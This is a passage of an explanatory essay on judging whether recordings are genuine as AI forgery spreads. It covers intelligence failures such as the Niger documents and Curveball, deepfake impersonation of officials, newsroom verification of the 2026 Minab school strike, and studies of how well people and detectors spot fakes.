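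Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, imagines a country that confuses eavesdroppers by adding ten convincing deepfake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting. Any given intercept then has only about a 9% chance of being genuine. A recruited source inside the government may not know what anyone said but may know which calls took place. Eavesdroppers could use that information to pick out the genuine intercepts and learn what was said.

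Suppose such a source is as accurate as the hypothetical check in the last section, vouching for 90% of genuine calls and 5% of fake ones. If it vouches for a call, the chance that the call is real rises from 9% to 64%. A second source of the same quality vouching for the call raises the chance to 97%, but only if the two learned about the call by separate routes. If both heard about it from the same colleague, the chance stays at 64%.

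Mulligan also argues that people should treat digital messages as "lower-trust by default". A friend who asks for money face to face is probably in trouble, but the same request by email or phone is more likely to be a scam. Older methods of espionage avoid this problem. In a dead drop, an agent leaves material at a hidden spot for an officer to collect, and the officer can be confident it came from the agent. This authenticates the source but does not verify the information, because the agent may still be lying or mistaken.

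AI also helps agents to lie. A paid source could give a language model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and old reports, and get back plausible new intelligence to sell. A careful source could run the model on a private computer so that no company would see the requests. With AI, anyone can now make photographs, videos and documents to support a false story. Fabricators used to have trouble producing these, and Mulligan writes that those who managed it had an intelligence agency behind them.

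Mulligan still expects human intelligence to hold up better than interception, because machines can't flood it in the same way. That seems right about numbers, since an adversary can generate thousands of fake calls in an afternoon, while each false agent has to meet an officer and survive vetting. But a single false agent can do enormous damage if the agency believes him, as the United States learned over Iraq.

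### Niger and Curveball

In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted them. The CIA also had copies, but its analysts did not examine them closely for months. President George W. Bush said in his January 2003 State of the Union address that the British government had learned of Iraqi efforts to buy uranium in Africa. Britain maintained that it had evidence other than these documents.

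The United States gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, in February. The inspectors soon found crude errors, including a letter with the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before the letter's date. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's head told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. An agency official told *The New Yorker* that someone using Google could have spotted the errors.

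Carelessness doesn't fully explain the case, even though the forgery was bad and no generator was involved. The documents also seemed to have support, because a foreign intelligence service had earlier sent Washington reports of the same deal. Those reports turned out to rest on the same forgeries, so the analysts had one source that looked like two. The inspectors exposed the documents largely with information that anyone could have looked up, which suggests that states don't always have better tools than the public. But the public couldn't have exposed them, because the documents stayed secret until after the invasion.

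"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed his accounts to the Americans, who circulated almost a hundred reports based on them. The Germans did not let American officers interview him, and only one US official met him before the war. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council, citing an eyewitness.

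A presidential commission that examined the failure in 2005 found that the estimate's claim about mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on one source, Curveball. The Pentagon's intelligence service had already exposed a supposedly corroborating source as a fabricator, but his account still went into Powell's speech. Satellite pictures also contradicted Curveball, showing a wall where he said trucks drove in and out of a building, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in 2004, and in 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made it up.

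The wall is the most worrying part of the story for anyone who relies on comparing independent sources. The comparison worked, but the analysts suspected deception, as good practice encourages, and explained the result away. Now that recordings are easier to forge, an analyst who dislikes one has a better reason to call it fake.

Many of the rules described above were meant to fix this failure. The National Intelligence University names the October 2002 estimate on Iraq among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that had ODNI evaluate how well the agencies' reports expressed uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. ODNI's list of policies also includes a 2020 memorandum on revised or recalled intelligence reports. An analyst following the present rules would have had to tell Powell's staff how little evidence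 supported the claim about the laboratories, though the staff might not have wanted to hear it.

### Officials who act outside the process

The rules govern analysts, but impostors can also call the officials whom analysts serve. In September 2024 Benjamin Cardin, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's recently departed foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller pressed him with loaded questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. He ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

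In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Also in May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that somebody was contacting senators, governors and business executives while posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some of them heard a voice like hers, and the impostor asked one for a list of people the president might pardon.

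A few weeks later, someone impersonated the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust*, an opinion piece, describes voice messages and texts sent in his name over the messaging app Signal to foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. A few recipients replied, and cybersecurity staff established only afterwards that Rubio had sent none of the messages.

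The recipients were among the best-protected people in government, but a message on a personal phone comes with no endnote or description of its source. Much like a citizen watching a clip, Cardin had only the caller's face, voice and questions to go on, and the questions gave the impostor away. He had an advantage afterwards, because his staff could ask the State Department, which could ask the Ukrainians. Officials can protect themselves in the same way by hanging up and calling back on a number they already have.

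Officials sometimes repeat false material that was not aimed at them. In May 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the country's Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called the Pakistani air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The quotation came from a fabricated front page circulating online. An analyst following ICD 206 would have had to look for the original article, and would not have found one.

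The same month, during a meeting with South Africa's president, Donald Trump held up a printed picture that he said showed the burial of white South African farmers. Reuters identified it as a frame from its own footage of aid workers with body bags in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the picture was authentic but misdescribed. US intelligence agencies could have checked it, but it did not come to Trump through them.

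More information may now reach leaders this way. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that intelligence agencies provide a shrinking share of what decision-makers see, as commercial firms sell satellite pictures, intercepted signals and AI-made analysis directly to governments. The article defends the agencies' methods, so its comparison is not disinterested, but it makes the fair point that a company selling speed has less reason to tell a minister how uncertain its answer is.

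### Greenland and governments with fewer means

Early in 2026, while President Trump was pressing for control of Greenland, a Danish territory, AI-made videos carrying the branding of established news organisations appeared on social media. They described a fictitious secret deal between Ukraine, Germany and France to send 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers without insignia to Greenland to stop an American takeover. The campaign also included false reports that Denmark was moving F-16 fighter jets promised to Ukraine to Greenland, and that the United States had arrested 400 Ukrainian refugees in violent protests over the island. SecAlliance, a company that tracks cyber threats, estimated that 3.03 million people saw the campaign, which researchers attribute to Russia.

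That estimate covers how many people saw the stories, but not how many believed them. The governments named in the stories could easily check them. Denmark knew where its jets were, France and Germany knew they had made no such deal, and US police records would show whether anyone had arrested 400 refugees. A reader in Nuuk, Greenland's capital, could look for the story on the news organisation's real website, but could not inspect a Danish airbase. The forgeries invented secret agreements, and a reader who suspects a secret agreement will discount a government's denial.

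Greenland's government is in a similar position to that reader. It serves about 57,000 people and has no spy satellites or foreign intelligence service, and Denmark handles its defence. If someone circulated a forged picture of foreign troops landing on a remote part of its coast, it would have to ask Copenhagen or Washington, either of which might have an interest in the answer. Other small states depend on allies similarly. Commercial satellites help. Mulligan notes that anybody can now order pictures that show details about 30 centimetres across, but a government still needs money to buy them and someone who can interpret them.

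City governments have even fewer means of checking. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each joined a video call with a man who appeared to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Berlin's mayor, Franziska Giffey, became suspicious when he brought up Ukrainian refugees who were supposedly cheating the German welfare system. Her office checked with the Ukrainian embassy, which confirmed that the caller was an impostor. Vienna's mayor, Michael Ludwig, finished his call without noticing anything wrong and posted about it on Twitter. The incident was first reported as a deepfake, but German journalists later concluded that the callers had probably reused footage of a real interview with Klitschko.

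## How newsrooms check recordings

The German journalists who connected the false Klitschko with a real interview used open-source investigation, which means establishing events from publicly or commercially available material such as videos and satellite images. They had no intercepts or informants. The practice spread during the Arab Spring of 2011, when people in Egypt, Libya and Syria posted far more video than newsrooms knew how to verify. Malachy Browne learned it at Storyful, a Dublin company that checked clips for news organisations, and later co-founded the visual investigations team at *The New York Times*. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he describes collecting material, plotting it on a map and a timeline, and asking questions until only a few explanations are left.

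The Iranian school in the Tomahawk dispute was Shajareh Tayyebeh, a primary school in the south-eastern city of Minab. An explosion destroyed it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war. Iranian state media reported between 165 and 180 deaths, and much of the early coverage used 175. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, and neither accepted responsibility. Reporters had to investigate from outside Iran, which makes Minab a hard test of their methods.

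### Tracing the clip

Reporters first need the recording in its original form. Social media platforms compress video and strip out metadata, and posts can vanish within hours. A Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) guide advises reporters to download the file immediately, because filming the screen loses both quality and metadata. The most important clip from Minab lasted seven seconds. Mehr News, an Iranian state agency, posted it on 8 March, so the first source to check was one of the parties to the war.

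Next, a reporter tries to reach whoever filmed the recording. That person can say where they stood and may have footage from just before and after. In Iran this was nearly impossible. The government shut down the internet on the opening day and kept most foreign journalists out, and the authorities reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media. For *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Associated Press reporters spoke to a resident who relayed several families' accounts, then checked the details against lists of the dead and rights groups' chronologies. In June, more than three months after the attack, Sky News announced a film with what it called the first reporting from the ground in Minab by Western journalists.

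Reporters also search for earlier copies of a clip, using reverse image tools such as TinEye and Google's. A copy posted before the event proves that the clip shows something else. Finding no earlier copy is much weaker evidence, since the tools search only what they have indexed. At Minab, the surroundings in the video also helped to date it. Brumfiel (2026), in *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, traced the camera to a housing development under construction across the street from the compound. Satellite images show that an airstrip occupied that land until 2024. The sign at the entrance to a health clinic also matched, and the clinic opened only in 2025, so Mehr could not have taken the clip from an archive of some earlier war.

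### Place and time

Geolocation, or working out where a camera stood, is mostly patient comparison. Bellingcat, an online investigations group, was the first to place the Mehr clip. Reuters explained in a note under a still from the clip, published with Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (2026), that the buildings, trees, utility poles, wall and road layout matched satellite images of the area. AI can speed up the search. Bellingcat tested 24 language models on locating photographs, and Google's AI Mode did best, but Bellingcat's researchers still want a person to confirm the answer. Chatbots can get locations wrong, as they did when they placed a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv.

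Shadows help newsrooms work out what time a recording was made. If a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon. On a given day that happens once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. Free tools such as SunCalc calculate the sun's position for any place and date. Shadows can't establish the date by themselves, because the sun takes almost the same path on two dates in most years.

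Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* applied this method to later footage from Minab and found that missiles had hit the area in two waves, with the school apparently hit in the first. The provincial governor told an Iranian news agency that the strike came at around 10:45. A satellite image taken about 15 minutes earlier showed no damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The image gives an earliest possible time for the strike that doesn't depend on Iran's account.

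### Angles, satellite images and fragments

A second recording is very useful for checking a clip if someone else filmed it. Reporters line up clips by a sound or flash that appears in all of them, as the *Minnesota Star Tribune* did with the gunshots in bystanders' videos of the Minneapolis shootings. Two early videos from Minab appeared on social media within about half an hour of each other. Once Browne had verified where they came from, he could say that the school and the military site beside it had both been struck in the same initial wave. This suggested that whoever was already bombing military sites in the area was responsible. Bellingcat analysed another video, filmed from more than 2.5 kilometres away, that shows at least ten missiles landing.

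Planet, a commercial satellite company, supplied the evidence that either side would have found hardest to arrange. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used Planet's images to show that the strike had also hit the clinic and other buildings. NPR later counted seven buildings. Two researchers at Oregon State University agreed that the marks in the images looked like detonation points. Jeffrey Lewis of Middlebury College, who specialises in satellite images, saw "very precise targeting". Associated Press (2026) reported that the damage formed a tight pattern. A single stray missile is unlikely to have hit several buildings in one compound.

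Newsrooms also need to know where satellite pictures come from. Early in the war, the Chinese company MizarVision published many images of the region. Krishna Karra of Bloomberg News says in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* that many turned out to be a Western supplier's pictures with the colours shifted or the detail sharpened by AI. An analyst who used a MizarVision picture to confirm the original would have counted one source as two, the same mistake made with the Niger documents.

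Identifying the missile took both the footage and knowledge of which countries had such weapons. Lewis thought the missile in the Mehr clip looked consistent with a Tomahawk and unlike any known Iranian cruise missile, though the poor picture quality made precise identification difficult. Of the countries fighting, only the United States was known to have Tomahawks, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already told reporters that the Navy opened its attack with them.

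The other evidence was a set of photographs of fragments, which Iran said came from the scene. *The New York Times* compared them with a database of weapon remnants from earlier wars. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* explains that a component made by Globe Motors and a circuit board matched parts of Tomahawks photographed in Yemen. The match identifies the fragments but can't show where they were found, so for the location a reader has to trust Iran or look at the other evidence.

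The missile in the Mehr clip is probably hitting the clinic, and smoke is already rising from the part of the compound where the school stood. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, says that the Tomahawk's outline appears in footage of the second wave. The clip that best identifies the weapon therefore does not show the missile that hit the school, so the case for American responsibility depends on the inference that both waves belonged to one operation. The inference is a good one, since the same compound was struck twice in one morning with similar precision, but a careful reporter would make clear that it is an inference.

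### What detectors add

Newsrooms use experts and software to judge whether a clip is synthetic. Brumfiel thought the Mehr clip was authentic because AI-made videos of the war usually had no details of a specific place unless it was a famous landmark, and many got the physics of an explosion wrong. He did not cite a detector score. His reasoning was sound in March 2026 but will not stay reliable, because someone with a few photographs of an ordinary street can give them to an image or video generator. Google Earth's image generator let anyone start from a real view of any place on the map, until Google reversed course after journalists and others objected. The Mehr clip also matches satellite pictures that Iran did not make, which is stronger evidence that it is authentic.

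Deepfake-Eval-2024 tests detection software on video, audio and images that circulated online in 2024, drawn from 88 websites in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine files, the best freely available detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of trained forensic analysts. The older sets mostly contained fakes made in laboratories by known methods, and a detector trained on one generator's output may miss fakes made by another.

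Those fakes now look crude, and the 2026 results come from individual cases. In July the tools that examined Senator McConnell's photograph produced different results. Google's detector looks for a watermark, which should make it the most reliable type, but in October Full Fact found that it had wrongly marked politicians' pictures as AI-generated. Hany Farid, who builds detectors himself, told Browne's team that detection is struggling to keep up with generation.

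Schellmann and colleagues found that reporters have trouble using even a detector that works. The typical output is a confidence rating, such as 70% likely to be genuine, but an editor has to either print the photograph or leave it out. Even if the ratings were accurate, a newspaper that printed ten such photographs would expect three to be fake. Readers want to know whether the picture is real, and the reporter often can't explain the rating to them because the software doesn't show why it arrived at 70% rather than 90%.

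The same rating also means different things for different photographs. If a detector's makers calibrated it on an even mix of genuine and fake pictures, a 70% rating that a picture is genuine has a likelihood ratio of 70 divided by 30, or about 2.3. A reporter who has spoken to the photographer and matched the place, and is already 90% sure the picture is genuine, should become 95% sure. If the picture came from an anonymous account and the reporter gives it a 20% chance of being genuine, the rating raises that chance to only 37%. The rating shouldn't change the decision much in either case.

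Henk van Ess, a Dutch trainer in online investigation, advises running a file through several detectors and comparing the results. Two independent ratings of 70% would raise the estimate for the anonymous picture from 20% to 58%. But detectors trained on the same collections of fakes will tend to miss the same forgeries, so the second rating may add very little. Princeton CITP recommends treating each tool as one component in a longer workflow.

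### One altered detail

Van Ess thinks the hardest forgeries to catch are 99% real. He imagines a genuine photograph of a soldier at the scene of an atrocity in which someone has changed only the badge on the uniform. Viewers would use the badge to identify the army responsible, so changing 1% of the picture would lead them to blame the wrong country.

This photograph would pass most of the steps above. The street is real, so it matches the satellite image, and the shadows are right for the time of day. A witness would confirm the killing and might remember taking the picture. Footage from another angle would match the photograph too, unless the camera was close enough to show the badge. A detector that gives one score for the whole image could also miss the altered badge, because nearly everything else in the image came from a camera.

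Van Ess says reporters should use both detection software and traditional detective work, because relying on either alone will probably fail. Combining them works best when both examine the same detail. If an accusation rests on a soldier's badge, for example, a reporter can look for another photograph of the soldier, ask a uniform specialist whether the badge belongs with the rest of the kit, and run the software on that part of the picture alone. If the forger started from a published photograph, a reverse image search may turn up the original. If not, the reporter needs the photographer's own file or a signed record of its edits, and most pictures from war zones still lack such a record.

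### Showing the work

Reuters published the coordinates where the Mehr clip was filmed. Anyone could enter them in a map and judge whether the wall and the road matched the clip. This requires less trust than an institution's statement that a clip passed its checks, because even a viewer who doesn't trust Reuters can make the comparison.

Browne's team includes the evidence in the story and sometimes adds a section on method or a thread on social media. He says openness also brings in people who know more. Schellmann and colleagues want specialist teams to publish their checks step by step so that smaller newsrooms can copy them. They also point out that many readers don't know that editing, legal review and fact-checking happen before publication.

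Showing the work has limits. The coordinates help readers check where the camera was, but few readers could tell a Tomahawk from another cruise missile, so they still depend on Lewis for that. Jack Sapoch of Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, complains that people on X now simply disagree with published investigations, so findings start to look like one side's opinion. Readers also seldom see a newsroom's restraint. *Star Tribune* reporters followed an officer from clip to clip by his haircut but lost sight of him for a few frames, so they didn't report that he had left the scene.

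### What officials said, and what the inquiry found

Two days after the strike on the school, an Israeli military spokesman said he was not aware of any Israeli operation in the area. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. On 7 March President Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran", reasoning that Iranian munitions were inaccurate. The Mehr clip came out the next day. In late June Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us". Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026) reports that he also suggested AI might have made the pictures of the destruction.

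The military's own findings pointed to the opposite conclusion. The Associated Press noted on 6 March that, under Pentagon rules, the armed forces open a civilian-harm assessment only after deciding that they may be responsible, so the existence of one was a sign of possible responsibility. On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said that the preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported the same finding and said that the error involved outdated information about the target.

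Lewis had suggested that explanation a week earlier. Old satellite images showed him that someone had walled the school off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and he wondered whether American planners had ever updated their lists. Outsiders with commercial images and a seven-second clip reached the same conclusions as the military about whose missile it was and the likely kind of mistake, at about the time the military's conclusions leaked. In one of the worst incidents of the war, the gap in knowledge on those two points was much smaller than the difference in equipment would suggest.

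Geolocation could not show outsiders who had known what or what investigators had found, so they depended on officials who were willing to talk. A US official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but that the people who chose targets never learned of it. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the review in April and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Bloomberg described the unreleased review in September, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed its account. The newsletter is openly partisan and its headline mentions only AI, but its text also lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts among the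 causes.

Even counting the dead took longer than identifying the weapon. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, spent months studying public material before it could name 157 victims, 123 of them children. It puts the total between 157 and 168, below the 175 reported worldwide.

### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of 17 October 2023 an explosion hit the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, and officials reported hundreds of deaths. Several large news organisations first cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. Visual investigation teams then analysed the footage, and some reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press concluded that a rocket fired from Gaza had probably broken up in flight and that part of it had hit the hospital. *The New York Times* examined the object that many analysts had taken for that rocket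 and found that it had come from Israel and exploded about two miles from the hospital. News organisations published corrections and editors' notes. Columbia Journalism Review says the episode exposed the limits of visual investigation as a discipline.

The dispute was over genuine recordings, so better authentication would not have settled it. Browne calls the episode disappointing because newsrooms analysed the same material and reached different conclusions. He also stresses the need for the original footage. When a clip passes through a platform, its frame rate can change, and the frame showing a detonation may be lost.

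Minab was easier to attribute because only one country in the war had Tomahawks, so identifying the missile nearly identified who had fired it. Around Gaza City that night, both Israel and Palestinian armed groups were firing, and a flash in the dark was about equally likely under either account. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and enhancing the video could not raise it much. For Minab, reporters also had daylight, fragments and a commercial satellite image from minutes before.

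The US government said on 18 October that it did not think Israel was responsible, citing overhead images, intercepts and open sources. Outsiders could check only the open sources. People who distrusted Washington on Israel had no reason to change their minds, and this time newsrooms had no agreed public account to offer them instead.

### Staff, money and footage

Practitioners disagree about how much this work costs. GIJN's guide says that a newsroom doesn't need a team of 20 or a six-figure budget, and van Ess reckons that 60 to 70% of the work is human rather than technical. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at *The Guardian*, started with a laptop and a phone but says the work now needs very expensive software. Both views can be right, because matching a wall to a satellite picture is cheap, while identifying an unfamiliar weapon or reconstructing an explosion in three dimensions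 isn't. Emily Tripp, who runs Airwars, says that people in her field once promised that anybody could do it. *The New York Times* now buys the best satellite pictures, and charities have to compete with it in the same visual style.

AI saves some of the labour, but a person still has to check what it finds. Early in the war in Gaza, Browne's team had a model scan satellite images of areas that Israel had told civilians were safe. It found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs, and a reporter checked each one to make sure it wasn't an old crater or a water tower.

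Experience is also scarce. Browne says he has seen people in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they did not fully understand the analysis, and he expects shrinking budgets to hurt all but the largest organisations. Schellmann and colleagues list First Draft, which trained journalists in verification, as a former organisation whose work now continues in a university laboratory. They would like newsrooms to pool their checking, as wire services once pooled reporting. At present each newsroom tests its own tools, and software makers often build them without asking reporters what they need.

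Newsrooms must also deal with forgeries of their own journalists. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders has counted at least 100 journalists impersonated in 27 countries. Each case takes staff time, because the newsroom has to establish what the reporter really said and publish a denial. Impersonation also makes it harder to check recordings with witnesses, since a witness in a dangerous place now has reason to doubt that a call from a well-known correspondent is real.

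The supply of footage has become unreliable as well. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* remembers huge amounts of video from Syria and Ukraine, then far less from Iran and Gaza, which made it impossible to compare clips. She thinks people who want to commit abuses have learned how dangerous video is to them. By contrast, Hadi Al Khatib, founder of the Syrian Archive, a collection of war footage, says so much material comes out of Gaza, a small area, that he finds it hard to tell one incident from the next. Satellite companies can also stop supplying pictures, as Planet did with its daily images of the Middle East in April 2026.

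Much of the material that reaches investigators is no longer publicly accessible. Robert Trafford of Forensic Architecture says most of the Gaza material his team has used comes through Telegram channels and private groups, some of which admit the investigators only because members already trust them. An investigation that starts in such a group can be just as sound, but readers who want to repeat it can't get in.

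## How citizens judge recordings

Suppose the clip of soldiers firing on a crowd appears in someone's feed between a recipe and a football highlight. The viewer watches for a few seconds and perhaps notices who posted it. Some people read the replies or a note from other users. A few search for the event or ask a chatbot whether the clip is real. Viewers usually move on without reaching a firm conclusion.

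According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026), 69% of people in the Reuters Institute's latest international survey watch news videos on social media or video networks, 14 percentage points more than in 2021. Only 23% watch them on publishers' own sites, down 10 points. People who get their news from a feed will see a newsroom's check of a video only if someone posts it there.

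### Judging by eye

Until recently, research suggested that people could barely spot fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people did about as well as chance. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) summarises a cross-country study in which people often did no better than guessing on images, audio and text, and tended to mistake AI-made items for human work. This research predates Sora 2 and Veo 3, two of the generators that made realistic video easy to produce in 2025.

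An overall score also doesn't show which mistakes people make. If half the clips in a test are fake, someone who accepts every clip as real scores 50%, and so does someone who rejects every clip as fake, including the genuine ones.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss fakes and how often they mistake genuine clips for fakes. They took 271 genuine clips of one person speaking to a webcam, at a podium or in a studio, and used seven recent video generators to imitate them. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students from technical universities, then judged five-second clips without sound. They caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the genuine clips. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two older collections. Their accuracy on genuine clips hardly differed between the collections, so the newer fakes were harder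 to spot. The public would probably do worse, since the volunteers knew they were looking for fakes and could replay each clip up to ten times.

Some generators fooled people much more than others. The volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, the highest rated of the seven generators in contests where people compare clips. They caught only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, made from the first frame of a genuine video. Since they also called 24% of genuine clips fake, they could not tell these LTX clips from real footage. Each generator's figure rests on little more than a hundred answers, but the gap between them is too large to be chance. Someone with one photograph of a politician at a podium could use the same method on a private computer, where no company could refuse the request.

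In an earlier test, fakes made by animating a still picture were the easiest to catch. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature. The viewers caught 79% of the clips that an earlier LTX model had made from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. The two tests used different subjects, so the fall from 79% to 25% does not measure exactly how much the fakes improved. But it suggests that advice about which kind of fake is easy to spot goes out of date quickly.

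People may have a fair idea of how often they are wrong. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults watched silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% correctly, almost exactly what they had predicted, and they misjudged fakes and genuine clips about equally often. However, they overestimated how well they did compared with other people by almost 13 percentile points on average. Participants who were surer of their judgments than their results justified were also more likely to call clips human-made, and more willing to share them with friends or family. The study can't show that certainty causes sharing.

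Still images give even more varied results. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports on a test of 192 people, who viewed images on a high-resolution screen in a quiet room, with no time limit and no internet. Those who judged images of war, disasters, politics and similar subjects caught far fewer fakes than those who judged everyday scenes. When the researchers sent the news-style images through apps such as WhatsApp and X several times, as happens when a picture goes viral, the share of fakes caught fell from 46% to 23%. It rose to 42% after participants looked at a couple of extra examples. A little practice evidently helps, although the test doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

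People did far better on portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* that 1,667 adults judged 85% of the images correctly after four practice images with feedback. The fakes came from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. But in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people spotted only a fifth of the fakes made by ChatGPT.

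| Study | What people judged | Fakes caught | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Clips of one person speaking | 53% | 76% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature clips | 57% | 64% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | News-type images | 40% | 79% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Everyday images | 58% | 80% |
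| Kim and colleagues | Portraits | 85% | 86% |
| *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* | Faces | 20% | 62% |

The spread in accuracy probably depends as much on the choice of pictures as on the people judging them. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose 120 difficult images and found 54% accuracy. An experiment with over 50,000 participants, cited in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, found 76% accuracy on synthetic photographs and 74% on genuine ones. Tests with hand-picked fakes may be the better guide to political forgery, because a forger can also make twenty versions for a few cents each and post the best one.

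Looking at a clip therefore gives viewers little evidence of whether it is real. In the earlier example of cheap forgery, a viewer who is as skilled as the DF26 volunteers and thinks the clip looks real should raise their confidence in it from 43% to only about 55%, far below the institution's 93%.

In the portrait test, accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties. Older people were also more overconfident in the American video study. In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey (*Ability to determine true versus false news, by age*), 59% of Americans under 30 said they found it difficult to tell true news from false, compared with 47% of those aged 65 and over. That question covers all news, so it doesn't measure the same skill, but the older group's relative confidence looks misplaced. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found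 that analytical thinking and internet skills helped people spot deepfake videos, while a good mood made them worse at it.

### Judging by ear

Recorded voices matter in politics because leaks are often audio recordings. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people were between 60% and 80% accurate at detecting cloned voices in a large proportion of studies. Listeners do better in their native language, and training can help, but a background in computing doesn't.

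Listeners may also have to decide whether a voice belongs to a particular person, and clones often fool them. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and the original voice to be the same person on about 80% of trials, but they correctly identified a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

Audio also gives citizens less to check than video does. Viewers can sometimes match a wall in a video to a satellite picture or measure a shadow, but a recording of a minister's voice in a private room has no such details. Testing it requires the original file, another person who was in the room, or the minister's own account, and ordinary listeners can seldom get the first two.

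### Too much doubt

Telling people to be suspicious helps those who miss fakes but not those who reject genuine recordings. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested such a warning on American participants in 2020. They filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, then made a deepfake of the same speech. Half the participants saw a notice above the video warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

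Among people who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the share who thought it was fake from 24% to 35%. But it also made people who watched the genuine version more suspicious, and participants could not tell the two versions apart with or without the warning. In a second experiment, people watched a real 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Those who saw the warning were more likely to think the clip was fake, and some took away a different idea of Romney's position.

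Newer experiments have found similar effects. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed explainer videos about generative AI to some of 897 Canadian adults and found that learning about the technology made news less believable. In *Seeing is not believing*, a smaller study of 100 people, participants who first watched AI videos doubted genuine videos more than those who had seen only genuine ones, even though the AI videos were clearly labelled.

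It is harder to show that the public is growing more sceptical. In the 2025 image study, 89% of people judging news-type pictures said they would assume AI when they couldn't decide, which the paper calls a crisis of trust. Yet the same people called only about 30% of the pictures AI-generated, when half were, so they seem to have been less suspicious than they said. Sarfraz and colleagues also report a general bias toward assuming that clips are synthetic, but by their averages people called about 47% of the clips AI, when half were. Viewers doubted genuine nature scenes most, taking them for AI about half the time.

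In these tests, people still accept most genuine recordings. The researchers did not ask similar people the same question year after year, so the results can't show whether that share is falling. The warning experiments show that doubt can rise quickly when somebody encourages it, and a politician who appears in an embarrassing video has a strong incentive to encourage it.

### What people say they do

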